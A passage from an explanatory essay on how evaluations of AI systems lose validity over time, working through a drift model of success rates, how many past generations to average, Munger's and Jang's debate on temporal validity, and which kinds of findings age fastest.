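Rules can change which cases a record contains. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) cites research on publishing death rates after surgery. Publication rewarded hospitals for choosing healthier patients and seems to have led to worse outcomes for sicker ones. If a hospital published the success rate of its AI system, its doctors might likewise stop using the system on difficult cases. The success rate would then rise even if the system's advice had not improved.

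### A model of drift

In the hierarchical model, success rates vary around a fixed average, so the age of a record makes no difference. To allow for drift, suppose instead that the true success rate moves by a random amount from each generation to the next, for any of the reasons above or because the model changed. The steps average zero and have variance q². Independent variances add up, so after g generations the steps contribute g × q². The record also has an error variance of its own, v, because it covers a limited number of cases. As a prediction of the current success rate, it therefore has a variance of

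v + g × q²

As before, a single fresh case has a variance of 0.25, so the record's equivalent sample size is

n = 0.25 ÷ (v + g × q²)

If q is 0.05, a typical step is 5 percentage points. After one generation, a perfect record (v = 0) is as informative as 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 100 fresh cases. After six generations, it is only as informative as 0.25 ÷ 0.015, or about 17 fresh cases.

| Age of the record in generations | Worth of 100 old cases | Worth of 1,000 old cases | Worth of unlimited old cases |
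|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 6 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

More old data reduce v, but they have no effect on g × q², because they contain no information about what happened afterwards. At a gap of 14 generations, a hundred cases are worth almost as much as a million. (The formula exaggerates the loss at very large gaps, since a success rate can't drift below 0 or above 100 percent.)

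If success rates tend to rise, an evaluator can estimate the average change per generation, d, and add g × d to the old rate to estimate the rate for a model g generations later. Any error in d is multiplied by g, which adds g² × Var(d) to the variance of the estimate. This formula assumes that the errors in d and the old rate are uncorrelated, which may be false if both come from the same data.

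For example, an evaluator who has measured five past steps perfectly can estimate d, the trend per generation, with a variance of 0.0025 ÷ 5 = 0.0005. At a gap of six generations, adjusting for this estimated trend adds 36 × 0.0005 = 0.018 to the variance, and the record's worth falls from 17 cases to about 8. But if rates rise by 3 points per generation, ignoring the trend makes the prediction 18 points too low. On average, adjusting helps only if the true trend is larger than the standard error of its estimate, which is about 2.2 points here.

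### How far back to look

An evaluator can also average results from several past generations. A longer window reduces noise by adding cases, but the added cases are older and may be out of date. The next table assumes 25 outcomes per generation, with the newest outcomes one generation old and q still at 0.05.

| Generations averaged | Variance from chance | Variance from drift | Equivalent sample size |
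|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0031 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0047 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0096 | 24 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0179 | 14 |

Averaging four generations works best here. Averaging 20 is worse than using only the latest, even though it uses 20 times as many cases. With 400 outcomes per generation, noise would be low enough that using the latest generation alone would be best.

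Using every generation but giving older ones less weight is better still. In this example, the best weights fall by 39 percent with each generation further back, which makes the whole record as informative as 39 fresh cases. The choice of window matters less when outcomes are slow. If the newest results are six generations old, even the best window is only as informative as about 13 fresh cases.

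All of this depends on q, which is hard to measure. If two successive records have 100 cases each, drift contributes 0.0025 to the variance of the difference between their success rates, and chance contributes 0.005. Someone who attributed all of that variance to drift would conclude that old evidence goes out of date three times as fast as it does.

### Munger on temporal validity

The drift model assumes that future changes will be about as large as past ones. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that social scientists often can't rely on this assumption. Munger defines temporal validity as the extent to which a past finding applies to a future setting.

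When researchers apply a study's result to a new place, they usually adjust for differences between the two places, such as people's age or income. This works if they have measured every difference that matters and the study included some people of each kind found in the new place. Munger points out that new kinds of difference keep appearing over time. For example, government censorship used to produce favourable news coverage, but this stopped working once enough people had phones with cameras and internet access. Researchers couldn't have learned this from any amount of older data, because nobody in those data had a smartphone. An old AI record has the same gap if people now give AI a new kind of task.

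Munger accepts that old results sometimes carry over well. One project used census data from 166 combinations of country and year to study how having more children affects families. Data from more than 50 of them were usually enough to predict the effect in others without bias, but a strict two-child policy would have made those predictions unreliable. Munger thinks other errors matter more than the passage of time for most questions in social science, and worries mainly about subjects that change quickly, such as online behaviour.

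Munger proposes collecting simple descriptive data continuously, because keeping it up to date costs much less than running new experiments. However, some data can't come any faster. For example, the United States elects a president only every four years. Rubin quotes a 2026 paper in which Munger compares the speed of an experiment with the speed at which its subject changes, a ratio similar to the generation gap.

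In a later version of the argument, Munger reasons that applying a result to a new setting requires knowledge of that setting, and nobody has knowledge of the future. Jang and colleagues reply that this standard is too high, because researchers can learn how something works even from a finding that soon goes out of date. They also argue that researchers can explain many changes by studying how people adapt to new incentives.

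METR's trials support both sides. In 2025, Becker and colleagues listed the possibility that developers who relied heavily on AI would be less likely to take part. METR could therefore foresee the direction of the later problem but not its size, which it learned only by running the second trial.

A possible compromise is to calculate how wrong an old result could be under different assumptions and let readers choose the ones they find believable. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* derives limits on how fast an estimate's uncertainty grows with time.

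### Exponential ageing

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a simpler rule for how evidence ages. They consider an organization that has to decide, for example, whether to keep using an AI system. If its confidence in the decision starts at C₀ and it collects no new evidence, then after a time t its confidence is roughly

C₀ × e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of decay. Suppose confidence starts at 90 percent and halves every year. If the organization requires at least 70 percent, it will need new evidence after about four months.

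Srivastava and Sah say the formula is only an illustration, and they don't estimate λ for any system. They add that real evidence often loses value suddenly, for instance when regulations change, and that a better model would let λ vary.

The formula also conflicts with another part of their paper, where they say that confidence should fall towards whatever it would be with no evidence. The formula makes it fall to zero. An organization that would be 50 percent confident without any evidence would, after about ten months, be less confident than if it had never collected any. This is easy to repair by letting only the extra confidence decay:

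0.5 + 0.4 × e^(−λt)

With the same λ, confidence then takes a year to reach 70 percent, three times as long as before, so the choice of formula matters as much as the rate.

In the drift model with q at 0.05, a perfect record is worth 100 cases after one generation, 50 after two, 33 after three and 25 after four. If its worth halved with every generation, the last two figures would be 25 and 12.5. An exponential rule therefore undervalues old records under steady random drift when there are no newer ones to replace them. The best weights in the earlier example did fall exponentially, but only because newer records had made the older ones partly redundant. After a sudden change, an exponential rule overvalues everything collected before the change.

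### Which findings last

Different conclusions from the same study can become outdated at different rates. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model tested in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a successor from the same family, but only three studies had clearly repeated any tests on a newer model.

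These figures describe the 40 studies, not the field, because Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects. Iacono also coded all of them alone. Despite the title, the paper doesn't estimate a half-life or any other rate of decay. Its main contribution is the question of how long each type of claim is likely to remain true.

| Type of claim | Example | How quickly it is likely to go out of date |
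|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | One model is more accurate than another | Quickly, after a major new release |
| Behaviour of a product | How often it refuses requests, or what it costs | Quickly, when the model or the software around it changes |
| Pattern of errors | Which kinds of case a model gets wrong | Varies, since a pattern can outlast a change in the score |
| Effects on people and institutions | Whether users trust it, or how it changes their work | Often more slowly |

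Nobody has tested this proposed classification, but it seems reasonable. For example, GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of a set of programming problems and GPT-5 solved 74.9 percent, although Iacono notes that the tests differed in other ways too. Any ranking that included GPT-4o would therefore soon have been out of date. As with GPT-4, one name can also cover several models. Some requests to Claude Fable 5 that set off its safeguards went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

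Some findings from METR's first trial may stay valid longer than others. The 19 percent slowdown was specific to the tools tested and was probably out of date within a year. The finding that AI helps less when developers already know the code well might last longer, because it depends partly on what experienced people can do without help. The trial also found that developers thought they had saved time when they had lost it. That finding is about people, so on Iacono's view it might last longest.

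Nobody has properly tested whether the finding from METR's first trial still holds. METR said in its 2026 survey that it knew of no other study that had compared people's estimates of their productivity with experimental results for the same people. In that survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR tentatively attributes this to staff knowing about the first trial and lowering their estimates. If developers in general did the same, publishing the finding would have helped to make it out of date.

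Iacono recommends that researchers choose in advance a small set of cases that could change their conclusion, such as difficult or safety-critical ones, and test each important new model on them. These tests are much cheaper than repeating a whole study, but they can't show whether doctors have started using a model's advice differently or whether outcomes have changed for patients treated without it. A hospital would have to track both separately.
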